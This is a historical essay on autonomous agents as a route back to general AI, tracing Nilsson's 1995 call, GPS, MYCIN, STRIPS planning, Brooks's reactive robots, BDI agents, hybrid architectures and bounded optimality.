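# Autonomous agents as the way back to general AI: the arguments of the 1990s and early 2000s and what became of them

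## The goal AI began with, and Nilsson's call to return to it (1956 to 1995)

In 2002 the computer scientist Eduardo Alonso argued in *AI Magazine* that research in artificial intelligence (AI) should centre on agents, interactive systems that act on their own. He argued that new computing environments such as the internet required agents, and that building them brought the field closer to its original goal, a machine of general competence. Researchers began pursuing that goal in the 1950s but later turned to narrower work, and in 1995 Nils Nilsson, a senior figure in the field, called on them to return to the original goal.

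### Agents, autonomy and general competence

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in information from an environment and acts on that environment to pursue goals, deciding for itself what to do. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect, including other agents. Autonomy means making decisions and carrying out tasks without step-by-step human direction. General competence is the ability to do many kinds of tasks well, including tasks the designer did not foresee.

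Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two researchers working in Britain, gave a description of agents in 1995 that much of the field adopted. It has four properties, and a program that looks after someone's travel can illustrate them all:

- **Autonomy:** the program picks a train and pays for it without asking for approval at each step.
- **Reactivity:** it notices changes in its environment and responds in time, so when the railway cancels the train it finds another.
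- **Proactiveness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. It sees that the traveller's passport will expire before the trip and starts the renewal unprompted.
- **Social ability:** it exchanges messages with people and with other agents, such as a hotel's booking program.

Wooldridge and Jennings called this the weak notion of agency because fairly ordinary software can meet it. A stronger notion, which they expected to cause more argument, adds mental states such as belief and intention.

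Autonomy is the hardest of the four to define. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, observed that many people would call a dog, and perhaps even a worm, intelligent, but not a chess computer, even though no dog plays chess. They attributed this to the chess computer's lack of autonomy. They defined a goal as a pair, G = (s, F), where s is the system's current state and F is a set of final states that does not contain s. A system pursues the goal by looking for operations that lead from s into F. They conceded that this definition excludes goals of staying in the same state, such as keeping warm. A chess computer has goals in this sense and divides them into subgoals, but all the subgoals serve a single top-level goal, winning the game, so the machine never has to choose what to pursue. An autonomous system has several independent top-level goals and selects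 among them. It does not have to invent these goals, just as someone who decides between television and the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both options existed beforehand.

Covrigaru and Lindsay also counted robustness as evidence of autonomy, meaning the ability to survive in situations so varied that nobody could have planned a response to each. Robustness in this sense resembles general competence, but an agent can be autonomous without being broadly competent. Most people regard a human infant as autonomous, though it can do very little. Nor does skill at a task require autonomy, since a chess computer plays superbly but makes no choices of its own. Anyone who holds that building autonomous agents leads to general AI therefore needs to explain why autonomy should bring general competence.

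### The General Problem Solver

The founders of AI wanted generality from the start. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, collects their statements in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). John McCarthy, in his proposal for the 1956 summer study at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Herbert Simon told an audience in 1957 that the range of problems machines could handle would, in the foreseeable future, become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI for the field's first sixty years.

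The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the most direct attempt at this. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw began it in the late 1950s. In its central method, means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks in a table for an operator, an action that reduces differences of that type. If the operator can be used, the program applies it and compares again. If something blocks the operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to it. Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car reduces. The car won't start because the battery is flat, so getting a repair shop to fit a new one becomes a subgoal. To do that, the parent has to tell the shop, which a telephone makes possible.

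The table of differences is meant to avoid blind search. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a program that tries them one by one will not solve any interesting problem.

GPS was general because nothing in means-ends analysis refers to a particular subject. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run the program on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, symbolic integration and proofs in logic. But for each task, a person first had to specify, in the program's format, the possible states, the operators, the differences that mattered and the operators that reduced them. This was manageable for a small puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody knew how to do it for medicine or for crossing a busy street.

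Raji and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the project failed, though it helped to establish general intelligence as a goal of the field. They cite Alison Adam's finding that people at the time blamed the failure mostly on problems of implementation. Few questioned whether a general problem solver with no body was a sensible goal, though agent researchers would later question it a great deal.

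### Expert systems: what narrowing bought and what it cost

Early AI programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and missing knowledge seemed the natural explanation. According to Hector Geffner's *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), some researchers responded by trying to write down all of common sense, which was the aim of the Cyc project. Others narrowed the domain until they could make all the relevant knowledge explicit, and their programs became known as expert systems.

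MYCIN is the standard example. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious bacterial infections. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. Under one rule, roughly, if the infection was in the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that the organism was *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as the identity of an organism, through the relevant rules to the facts they required, and prompted the physician for any fact it lacked. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so a second rule of strength 0.5 would raise the strength of the evidence for *Bacteroides* from 0.7 to 0.85.

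Performance did improve. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. No general problem solver had come close to expert standard in a subject that mattered to people outside AI.

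Expert systems also had a design advantage. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) defined them by their explicit representations of knowledge, and contrasted them with programs such as payroll systems. A payroll system also contains knowledge of tax rules, but in a form tied to a single use, so a programmer who wanted tax advice from it would have to recode the rules. MYCIN's rules were separate from the code that applied them, so Stanford researchers could remove the medical rules, keep the code under the name EMYCIN, and load it with rules about lung disease.

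A case that McCarthy described in 1984 shows most clearly what MYCIN gave up. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. A physician knows that the fluid loss needs treatment too. MYCIN had no rule for this, and no concept of a patient, death or events over time from which it could have inferred it. It also took no action itself. A physician examined the patient, typed in the findings and decided what to do with the advice, and MYCIN was safe to use only because the physician had the general competence it lacked.

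The field as a whole went the same way. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck on "the rough shattering of AI into subfields". She wrote that each subfield settled for "smaller, more modest, and measurable advances", while the founders' vision came to seem an improbable dream. A 1996 survey by Doyle and colleagues sorted AI research into ten areas, including multi-agent systems and cognitive modelling. Funding pressures also encouraged narrower work. During the "AI winter", the slump in funding and confidence that followed the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, companies and agencies looked to computing in general to solve their problems. Nilsson recalls that AI researchers grew content with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger systems.

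### *Eye on the Prize*

In this climate, Nilsson (1995) published *Eye on the Prize* in *AI Magazine* that June, asking the field to look again at its first goal. The article describes a major shift of emphasis from programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans to what Nilsson called performance programs, which are competent only in highly specialised areas. MYCIN and chess computers are performance programs in this sense.

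Nilsson did not think performance programs were a mistake. In the passage Alonso later quoted, he distinguished intelligent programs from the specialised systems they use, which he called tools. He wrote that building the tools is important, but that work on the tools alone had not moved AI closer to its original goal. He later summarised his argument more mildly, saying that researchers ought to put more effort into generally intelligent systems *in addition* to their work on tools.

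Nilsson also thought AI was at the beginning of another transition, and predicted that it would revive efforts to build programs of general, humanlike competence. These would use performance programs as tools "much like humans do". He called such systems "habile", an old word for skilful. He later explained that a habile system can *learn* to use tools, as people can.

Nilsson proposed, in effect, to automate the work that GPS and MYCIN had left to people. Given a problem and a set of tools, such as a route planner, a medical adviser and a statistics package, the program would have to recognise which tool, if any, fits the problem. It would then have to put the problem into the form the tool accepts, judge whether the answer makes sense, and act on it. When a new tool arrived, it would have to find out what the tool is good for. In the GPS experiments the researchers translated the problems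 for the program, and in MYCIN's case a physician did the translating, judged the answers and acted on them.

In 1996 Nilsson made the idea more concrete with a challenge, which he reprints in his history, to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building not adapted for robots. It should perform any task that people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, or learn to perform it from instruction and training, and it should work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not believe the builders could supply programs in advance for everything the occupants would ask, so the robot would have to plan, and to learn tasks its programmers had never thought of. The challenge turns the definition of general competence into a test, and the robot is plainly an agent, although Nilsson did not call it one.

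Nilsson had set out much of the article's position in 1983, in "Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001", his address as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He proposed that the core of AI was knowledge in declarative form, meaning statements a program can reason with, and that these statements should link to procedures and data structures made for particular problems. As in the 1995 article, a general reasoner would be central and could call on special-purpose machinery. He also suggested a "computer individual" with a continuing existence in time as a project to stimulate research. Expert systems were booming in 1983, and Nilsson was defining the scope of a maturing discipline. By 1995 he was arguing that the discipline's emphasis had moved away from its main goal.

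The 1983 design belongs to what the philosopher John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in 1985. The term normally means classical symbolic AI, such as GPS and MYCIN, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. Alonso used the term more loosely in 2002, when he wrote that the field should go back to GOFAI and that the "new GOFAI" should develop agents. He meant the old ambition much more than the old technique. The difference matters because several of the people who built agents in the following years thought that symbols and rules were the wrong way to reach the founders' goal.

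### Does work on tools bring the goal closer?

Chess is the best evidence for Nilsson's complaint. Researchers had assumed that a program would need general abilities such as planning and learning to play it well. In 1997, two years after the article, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet concludes that chess researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither the program nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. General abilities would be enough to solve chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general", so anyone who wants flexibility has to aim at it directly.

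The way researchers score specialised programs helps explain how the field could miss this for years. José Hernández-Orallo observes in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that once a task is precisely defined, researchers measure performance rather than intelligence, and that successful systems usually contain a great deal of built-in programming and knowledge about the task. A team can therefore raise its program's score by building in more of its own understanding of the task, without making the program any more general.

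Still, Chollet's verdict on chess does not hold for every specialised program. One counterexample is the checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote in the 1950s. It scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, then searched several moves ahead and calculated a second score from the positions it reached. The second score was presumably the better estimate because it drew on more of the game, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to it. In Nilsson's example, a position scores 22 at first and 30 after the search, and the new weights score it at about 27. The program beat a checkers master, Robert Nealey, in 1962, but in 1965 it lost all eight games it played against two contenders for the world championship. It only ever played checkers, but its way of learning foreshadowed temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton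 later worked out in general form and that is not specific to games. Temporal-difference learning became central to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

So a method invented for a specialised program may prove widely useful even if the program itself leads to nothing further. Geffner describes a style of research that depends on this. After the impasse of the 1980s, AI researchers increasingly stopped writing programs for ill-defined problems and turned to algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. A planner of this type, or a learning algorithm, is narrow because it maps one form of input to one form of output, but general because it works on every problem of that form, whatever the subject. Such algorithms do not fit obviously into Nilsson's division between general programs and performance programs, and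 his complaint seems right about the programs of the period but too harsh on the research. The word "alone" in his complaint still holds, since Samuel's learning rule became general only after somebody took it out of the checkers program and asked what else it was good for.

Another argument is that specialised systems are better to build than general ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives several reasons. In machine learning, any gain in performance depends on assumptions about the class of problems, so a system that concentrates on a narrow class can usually gain more than one that must divide its capacity among unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks at once can also reduce performance (negative transfer) when the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull it in conflicting directions. In living things too, improvement in one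 niche often reduces performance in others. And many of AI's milestones came from intense work on a single domain.

These points are a much stronger objection to a single mechanism that does everything equally well than to Nilsson's proposal, which keeps the specialised programs and puts something general in charge of them. The paper argues that models which look general do best through specialisation inside the model, an arrangement close to his. Its argument about capacity is also strongest for tasks that have nothing in common. The paper acknowledges that learning tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure, and much of the dispute over general systems is about how much structure the tasks people care about share.

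A more practical defence of specialised work was that people used the results. Nilsson (2013), in *Smart Tools*, describes impressive programs that helped physicians, scientists, engineers and business people with their daily work, often as parts of larger systems whose users may never have thought of them as AI. A research group that had to justify its budget in 1995 could point to programs like these, but it had nothing comparable to show for general intelligence.

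Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford went further and rejected the goal of human-level AI. They argued that it is in some ways too modest, since programs already outperform people in many areas, that aircraft fly without imitating birds, and that there is no shortage of humans anyway. Nilsson replied that many human skills remained beyond any program, and that two motives would keep researchers working on them. Employers would always want machines that could do what they now pay people to do, and scientists who want to understand the brain would go on building computational models of its functions. The first motive supports his argument better, because an employer who wants to fill a whole job needs a system that can decide which tool to use, while a scientist may be satisfied with separate models of vision and memory, which would only give AI two more tools.

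## How agents were designed (1985 to 1998)

Nilsson's office robot would have had to keep deciding for itself what to do next. Between 1985 and 1998, researchers proposed several designs for the part of an agent that makes such decisions. Jörg Müller (1998) called this part the control architecture in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*. The designers disagreed mainly about how much an agent should reason before it acts and whether it needs a model of the world to reason with.

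### Planning over a symbolic model

A deliberative agent keeps a symbolic model of the world and chooses its actions by reasoning over that model. In 1976, Newell and Simon gave a reason to expect this to work. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that a physical system that can build and manipulate symbol structures has what it needs for general intelligent action. If they were right, the main problems in building a general agent are describing the world in symbols and writing a good reasoner.

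Most planning programs of the period took their format from STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. Alonso (2014), in *Actions and Agents*, illustrates it with two blocks. Block A stands on block B, B stands on a table, and the goal is to have both blocks on the table. The planner stores the initial state as a set of facts, {OnTable(B), On(A, B), Clear(A)}, where Clear(A) means that nothing is on top of A. It stores the goal as another set, {OnTable(A), OnTable(B)}. For each action, a person lists the facts that must hold before it, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds.

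| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnStack(x, y) | On(x, y), Clear(x) | On(x, y) | Holding(x), Clear(y) |
| PutDown(x) | Holding(x) | Holding(x) | OnTable(x) |

PutDown(A) would add the missing fact, OnTable(A), but it requires Holding(A), which is not true yet. UnStack(A, B) requires On(A, B) and Clear(A), and both are true. It deletes On(A, B) and adds Holding(A) and Clear(B), so the state becomes {OnTable(B), Clear(A), Holding(A), Clear(B)}. PutDown(A) is now possible and replaces Holding(A) with OnTable(A). Both goal facts now hold in the model, so the plan is UnStack(A, B) followed by PutDown(A), though nothing has physically moved yet.

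STRIPS inherited means-ends analysis from GPS, and like GPS it works on any subject, not only blocks, that somebody has first put into its format. A planner could also coordinate several different abilities in one agent. HOMER, which Steven Vere and Timothy Bickmore described in 1990, was a simulated robot submarine. It took instructions in English with a vocabulary of about 800 words, planned how to carry them out, revised its plans along the way and answered questions about what it had done. Few programs of the time combined so many abilities, but HOMER worked only in "Seaworld", a two-dimensional world that Vere and Bickmore had made for it.

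### What Chapman proved about the cost of planning

Planning gets harder when goals interfere with each other. Suppose block c is on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is a stack with a on b and b on c. If a planner starts by putting b on c, it can't move a, because c is still on top of it. If it instead clears a and puts it on b, then b is stuck underneath. The planner has to move c to the table, then b onto c, then a onto b, so it must start on one goal, achieve the other, and then return to the first. Planners of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with this by leaving the order of steps open until there was a reason to choose one.

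A planner that leaves the order of steps open must determine whether a fact will hold in every possible order, and ten unordered steps can occur in 3,628,800 orders. Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), an MIT master's thesis that became a journal article in 1987, gave a test that avoids checking each order. Roughly, a fact is certain to hold at a given point in the plan if something earlier makes it true and no step that might come in between can undo it. The time this test takes grows only as a polynomial in the size of the plan. Chapman built the test into a planner, TWEAK, and proved that TWEAK's plans are correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

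The test works only for very simple actions, whose effects do not depend on the situation and are all listed. TWEAK therefore could not represent the fact that moving a block also moves whatever is on top of it. Because of these limits, Chapman called the program "almost useless as a real-world planner". Richer actions break the test because steps can have effects together that none has alone. Suppose block d has room for two others, and three unordered steps put a, b and c on it. Putting a on d requires a free place. Neither of the other steps can fill both places alone, but together they can. A test that checks steps one at a time will miss this, and checking every set of n steps means checking 2ⁿ sets.

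Chapman then proved that the difficulty is general. When actions can have side effects or effects that depend on circumstances, deciding whether a fact is certain to hold in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no algorithm was known to be fast in every case. He also proved that if effects are a function of the situation, planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

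Many researchers took these results as decisive evidence against symbolic AI. Alonso reports that they prove even refined planning techniques unusable wherever time is short. The theorems don't prove this, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which a planner may never encounter. Chapman guessed that practical problems would be hard too, but he called the question empirical. Planners that fix the order of steps early also avoid this particular problem, though Chapman believed they needed much more trial and error. Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, later found a mistake in the part of Chapman's theory about what is *possibly* true in a plan, but the part about what is certain held up. Tom Bylander and others meanwhile showed that planning is intractable in general even with restricted kinds of action. The theorems do rule out a planner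 that can describe any action, never makes a mistake and is always fast.

For general competence, the important question is which of these to give up. Chapman suggested giving up some generality. He had found that each subject he examined had a different efficient test, but that some patterns recurred across subjects. One such pattern is a resource, a quantity that some actions use up and others need, like the space on top of a block. He thought a planner with special methods for a few dozen patterns "might well cover most interesting domains". Nobody had shown that a few dozen would be enough, and the methods would have helped only with events the planner could foresee. Many planners made a new plan only after something unexpected happened, and Chapman thought this wasn't good enough in the real world, where some surprises are dangerous.

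### Brooks and robots without a world model

Chapman soon tried another approach. With Philip Agre, he built Pengi, a program that played a video game mostly by responding directly to the current situation, on the theory that everyday activity is largely routine and requires little new reasoning. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, used robots to make a more radical case.

Brooks's subsumption architecture (1986) divides a robot's control system into layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors for one activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and uses only the sensor data that activity needs. The layers run in parallel and share no model of the world. For a fixed period, a higher layer can replace a lower layer's input, which Brooks called suppression, or block its output, which he called inhibition. Otherwise, the lower layer runs on its own. A builder can therefore make a robot that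 avoids collisions, test it thoroughly, and then add a layer for wandering and another for fetching things.

Alonso illustrates the idea with a simplified design, a robot that collects samples on Mars. It has five rules, and the robot always follows the first that applies:

1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples and at the base, drop them.
3. If carrying samples and not at the base, travel up the gradient.
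4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. Otherwise, move at random.

The gradient could come from a radio signal that grows stronger towards the base. A robot that has just left the base follows rule 5 and wanders. If it comes to a boulder, rule 1 turns it away. When it finds a sample, rule 4 makes it pick the sample up, and rule 3 then takes it towards the base, with rule 1 taking over whenever something is in the way. At the base, rule 2 makes it drop the sample. Samples accumulate at the base even though the robot has no map, no plan and no internal representation of the mission.

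The rules also show how easily such a design goes wrong. Unless the base takes the samples away, the robot will detect the one it has just dropped, pick it up under rule 4, drop it again under rule 2, and never leave. This problem cannot be seen in any single rule because it comes from how the rules combine with the surroundings. Designers usually found such problems by running the robot and watching it.

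Luc Steels showed in simulation that several robots can share a task effectively by following simple rules. His robots collected samples on a distant planet. A robot carrying a sample dropped crumbs on its way, and a robot without one followed the crumbs, picking them up as it went. Trails formed to places with many samples and disappeared once the samples ran out. Because the crumbs marked the way, the group collected samples much more efficiently, even though no robot remembered where anything was.

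Brooks drew a general lesson from designs like these. According to Kirsh's reply to him, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Brooks held that 97 per cent of human activity works without concepts, through control mechanisms that people share even with insects. A creature does not need to maintain a model of its surroundings if it can look again whenever it needs to know something. It also needs to see very little for any one task. A robot collecting drink cans, for example, might begin to move its hand when its camera image stops shifting and contains a streak of red. Planning researchers, by contrast, had assumed that the senses deliver a tidy description of the world, like the facts about blocks A and B, and had worked on problems that exist only under that assumption. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) added that the design of conventional computers had influenced how AI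 researchers thought about thought, and that animal intelligence is organised completely differently.

If Brooks was right, the way to general competence was to build a complete artificial insect and keep adding layers. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. Even a jigsaw puzzle can be solved without it when the visible shapes and colours determine where each piece goes. But he doubted that success with insect behaviour showed how to produce more advanced intelligence.

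Kirsh's main argument was that a creature with concepts can recombine them, and so use what it learns about one object to think about others, including objects that are not there. Having the concept *red*, for example, includes recognising what red apples and red paint have in common and being able to consider whether something else might be red. A creature with concepts can also recognise someone it met last week, take advice, prepare for tomorrow and reason by analogy with an old case. The can collector's streak of red, by contrast, is useful only to the circuit that moves the hand. Kirsh also denied that concepts are too slow for everyday action, since a speaker composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within a fraction of a second.

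This seems to be the strongest argument against reactive design as a route to generality. An agent facing unforeseen tasks has to apply what it knows outside the setting where it learned it, and it has no obvious way to do so if its layers don't share information. Kirsh did not show that the information has to be in language-like symbols, and said that other computational structures might provide the same abilities.

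In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) of the University of Washington agreed with Brooks that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is a real environment too, and experiments there are cheaper and require less specialised skill. Someone who builds a mobile robot has to spend much of the project on sensors and wheels. Etzioni's group was building a software robot, or softbot, for the Unix operating system, and had soon run into the problem of planning with incomplete information, which he considered much closer to the core of AI.

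Brooks thought some of his critics had misread him. In a later passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020), he denies having ruled out all representation. He objected to explicit goals and to the traditional objective model with its list of individual objects, but his robots could have "representations which are partial models of the world". *New Approaches to Robotics* (Brooks, 1991) even describes behaviour-based robots that used plans, goals and learning without a central store of symbols. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2007) concludes that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and that they differ in having no central control. On this reading, Brooks and Kirsh were closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and the open question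 was whether abilities spread over many modules can combine as freely as concepts do.

The robots did not settle that question. Brooks's robots explored rooms, built maps and planned routes, but in 1998 Jörg Müller knew of no subsumption robot that could do a complex task requiring means-ends reasoning or cooperation. Alonso adds that what a reactive system learns is hard to transfer to similar situations or to other systems, and that there is no principled method for designing one. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling came closest to such a method. In their approach, the designer described an agent in logic, and a compiler turned the description into a circuit that reacted within a guaranteed time and manipulated no symbols. The agent was fast because the reasoning took place before it started running, but it could not add anything the designer had left out of the description.

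### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Another group of researchers kept symbolic reasoning but looked for ways to do less of it. They started from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that people form intentions because their time for thinking is limited. In his account, an intention settles what to do, which even a strong desire does not. Someone who intends to take the morning train no longer has to decide whether to go and can work out how to get to the station. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into an outline for a program, and in 1992 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a general procedure for running belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires for how it should be, and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to.

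The procedure is a loop. An agent in charge of a delivery van might believe that it is one o'clock, that the tank is half full and that the roads are clear. Its desires might include delivering on time and saving fuel.

The agent receives a message that a clinic needs a box of medicine by three, and it updates its beliefs. It then generates options from a library of plans: the motorway, which takes 40 minutes, and the coast road, which takes 70. It deliberates, chooses the motorway and adopts that plan as an intention. The plan is partial. It includes driving to the right exit and finding the clinic, but leaves parking until the agent knows more. The agent carries out a step, then collects new information and checks its commitments. If the clinic has the medicine, the agent drops the intention because it has been achieved. If an accident has closed the motorway, the agent drops the plan as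 impossible but keeps the goal, and it considers the coast road the next time round the loop.

Commitment saves computation in two ways. It gives the agent a definite problem, so once the agent has chosen the motorway, it only needs to plan for a journey by motorway. It also filters new options. Suppose a customer twenty miles in the other direction asks for a collection before three. The request is incompatible with the current intention, so the agent can discard it without working out what it would earn. The agent compares costs and benefits only for requests that pass the filter, such as one from a shop beside the motorway exit.

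Settling choices one at a time can greatly reduce the computation an agent has to do. If a day's work involves ten choices with five options each, an agent that keeps every choice open has 5¹⁰ combinations to compare, nearly ten million, and may have to start again whenever something changes. An agent that settles the choices one at a time, and considers only options that fit its earlier decisions, looks at fifty options at most. However, it may miss the best combination and may keep to a plan for too long.

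Rao and Georgeff distinguished several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success has become impossible, and an open-minded agent also gives up when it no longer has the goal. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish. When the world changed slowly, agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did best, because those that reconsidered more often wasted time. When holes came and went quickly, the agents that reconsidered more often did better. So the right amount of commitment depends on the environment, and a general agent would have to adjust it.

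BDI agents were more practical than planners because they rarely planned from scratch. Rao and Georgeff's original theory used a complicated logic in which an agent believes every logical truth, which no real machine can do. By 1995 they had simplified it for practical use. Beliefs became plain facts about the present, without "or" or "if", and the ways of reaching goals went into the plan library. Georgeff's Procedural Reasoning System, which used this design, handled simulated maintenance procedures for the space shuttle. But if no plan in the library deals with a flooded road, the agent has nothing to choose from until somebody writes one. The BDI cycle is a general way to choose among known courses of action, but general competence also requires new ones.

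### Hybrid designs

By the early 1990s many designers thought that an agent needed both quick reactions and plans. Innes Ferguson, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued that reactions alone are enough only if the situation always contains the cues that determine the right action, the agent has no wider constraints to reason about while it runs, and a fixed ranking of its goals works in every case. A robot that delivers mail against a deadline soon fails all three conditions, so it needs to plan, but it also needs to react quickly when somebody steps in front of it.

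The usual solution was to stack layers that used different methods. In 3T, which Peter Bonasso and colleagues described in 1996, the bottom layer contains skills such as following a wall or avoiding a collision. The middle layer contains routines, which turn skills on and off in the right order and try another method when one fails. The top layer is a planner, which selects routines to achieve larger goals, taking account of time and resources. On a mail round, the planner would decide the order of the offices, a routine would get the robot through a door, and a skill would keep it from bumping into people. The robot can keep reacting while the planner works, so a slow planner is less dangerous. The planner also has less to do, because it can treat "go through the door" as a single action. NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft in 1999, combined planning and execution in a similar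 way.

The difficulty then lies in connecting the layers. In Ferguson's TouringMachines (1992), a reactive layer, a planning layer and a layer that models other agents all receive input and propose actions at the same time. Special rules hide some input from some layers and discard some proposed actions. Jörg Müller points out that because any layer can conflict with any other, a complex application needs a great many of these rules, and keeping them consistent is very hard. In his own design, InteRRaP, a layer becomes active only when the layer below cannot deal with the situation, and commands pass back down one layer at a time. He concedes that this design is simpler but less flexible.

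Hybrid agents were the best engineering of the period and moved past the dispute over whether agents need models, but they did little to widen what an agent could do. People made the skills, the routines, the planner's descriptions of actions and the rules between layers for a particular robot and job. Despite the hybrids, Alonso still thought in 2014 that designers had to choose between deliberative systems that were sound in theory but impractical and reactive systems that were efficient but loosely designed.

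### The rational agent as a definition of AI

While designers argued about how agents should work internally, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defined an agent by its interaction with its environment, as anything that perceives that environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. For every possible sequence of percepts, an ideal rational agent chooses the action that it can expect to score highest on a performance measure, given those percepts and whatever knowledge it started with.

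The definition refers to *expected* success, so an agent can be rational and unlucky. In the authors' example, a man who looks both ways and crosses an empty street has acted rationally even if a door falls off a passing aircraft and hits him. The definition also does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. Mathematically, an agent is a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and Brooks's wiring, a STRIPS planner and a lookup table are all ways to implement such a function.

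This neutrality made the agent useful for organising a textbook. Earlier introductions tended to present AI as a collection of techniques, like the separate subfields McCorduck had complained of. Russell and Norvig could give every technique a place in one system. Vision and language understanding supply percepts, logic and probability keep track of the parts of the world the agent cannot see, search and planning find actions that lead to a goal, and learning improves all the others. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, lists the book's types of agent from simple to more capable: agents that react by rule, agents that keep a model, agents with goals, agents that weigh outcomes by their utility, and agents that learn. He notes that the book defines AI as the study of intelligent agents. Jörg Müller wrote in 1998 that the idea of autonomous programs in changing environments had refocused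 how the whole field defined itself, and cited the textbook as evidence.

### Bounded optimality

Russell thought perfect rationality was a flawed goal for AI because no machine can achieve it. Thinking takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. He observed that much of AI had aimed at something weaker, programs that *would* act perfectly if they ran infinitely fast. A chess program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game meets this standard, but on a real computer the search would take too long for it to make even its first move. Researchers usually started with such a program and then sped it up, but Russell doubted that the best program for a real computer would look anything like the best program for an infinitely fast one. Another idea was to let the agent reason about how much longer to think, but that reasoning also takes time, so it cannot be perfect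 either.

Russell's preferred definition, which he developed partly with Devika Subramanian, applies the standard of optimality to the program, where the earlier ones had applied it to each action:

*l\** = argmax over *l* ∈ *L(M)* of *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*)

Here *M* is the machine and *L(M)* is the set of programs it can run. Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behaviour that results when *M* runs program *l*, including delays. *E* is a class of environments, *U* is the measure of success, and *V* is the behaviour's expected score in those environments by that measure. The bounded optimal program, *l\**, is the one with the highest *V* for a given machine, class of environments and measure of success.

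A small example shows how this bears on the argument between Brooks and the planners. Suppose a robot has to take objects off a conveyor belt. A planning program needs eight seconds to find the ideal grip and scores 10 points if the object is still there, while a program of simple rules grabs at once and scores 6. If a fraction *p* of the objects leave the belt within eight seconds, the planner's expected score is 10(1 − *p*), so the rules score higher on average when *p* is greater than 0.4. On a machine ten times as fast, the planner needs less than a second and may well do better than the rules. The machine and the class of environments together determine which design is better.

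A proof of optimality also applied to only one exact machine, so it would have to be redone for every new computer. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard. Roughly, a program is asymptotically bounded optimal if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would make its worst-case performance as good as any other program's. Proofs were still difficult for practical problems and tended to depend on the details of the case.

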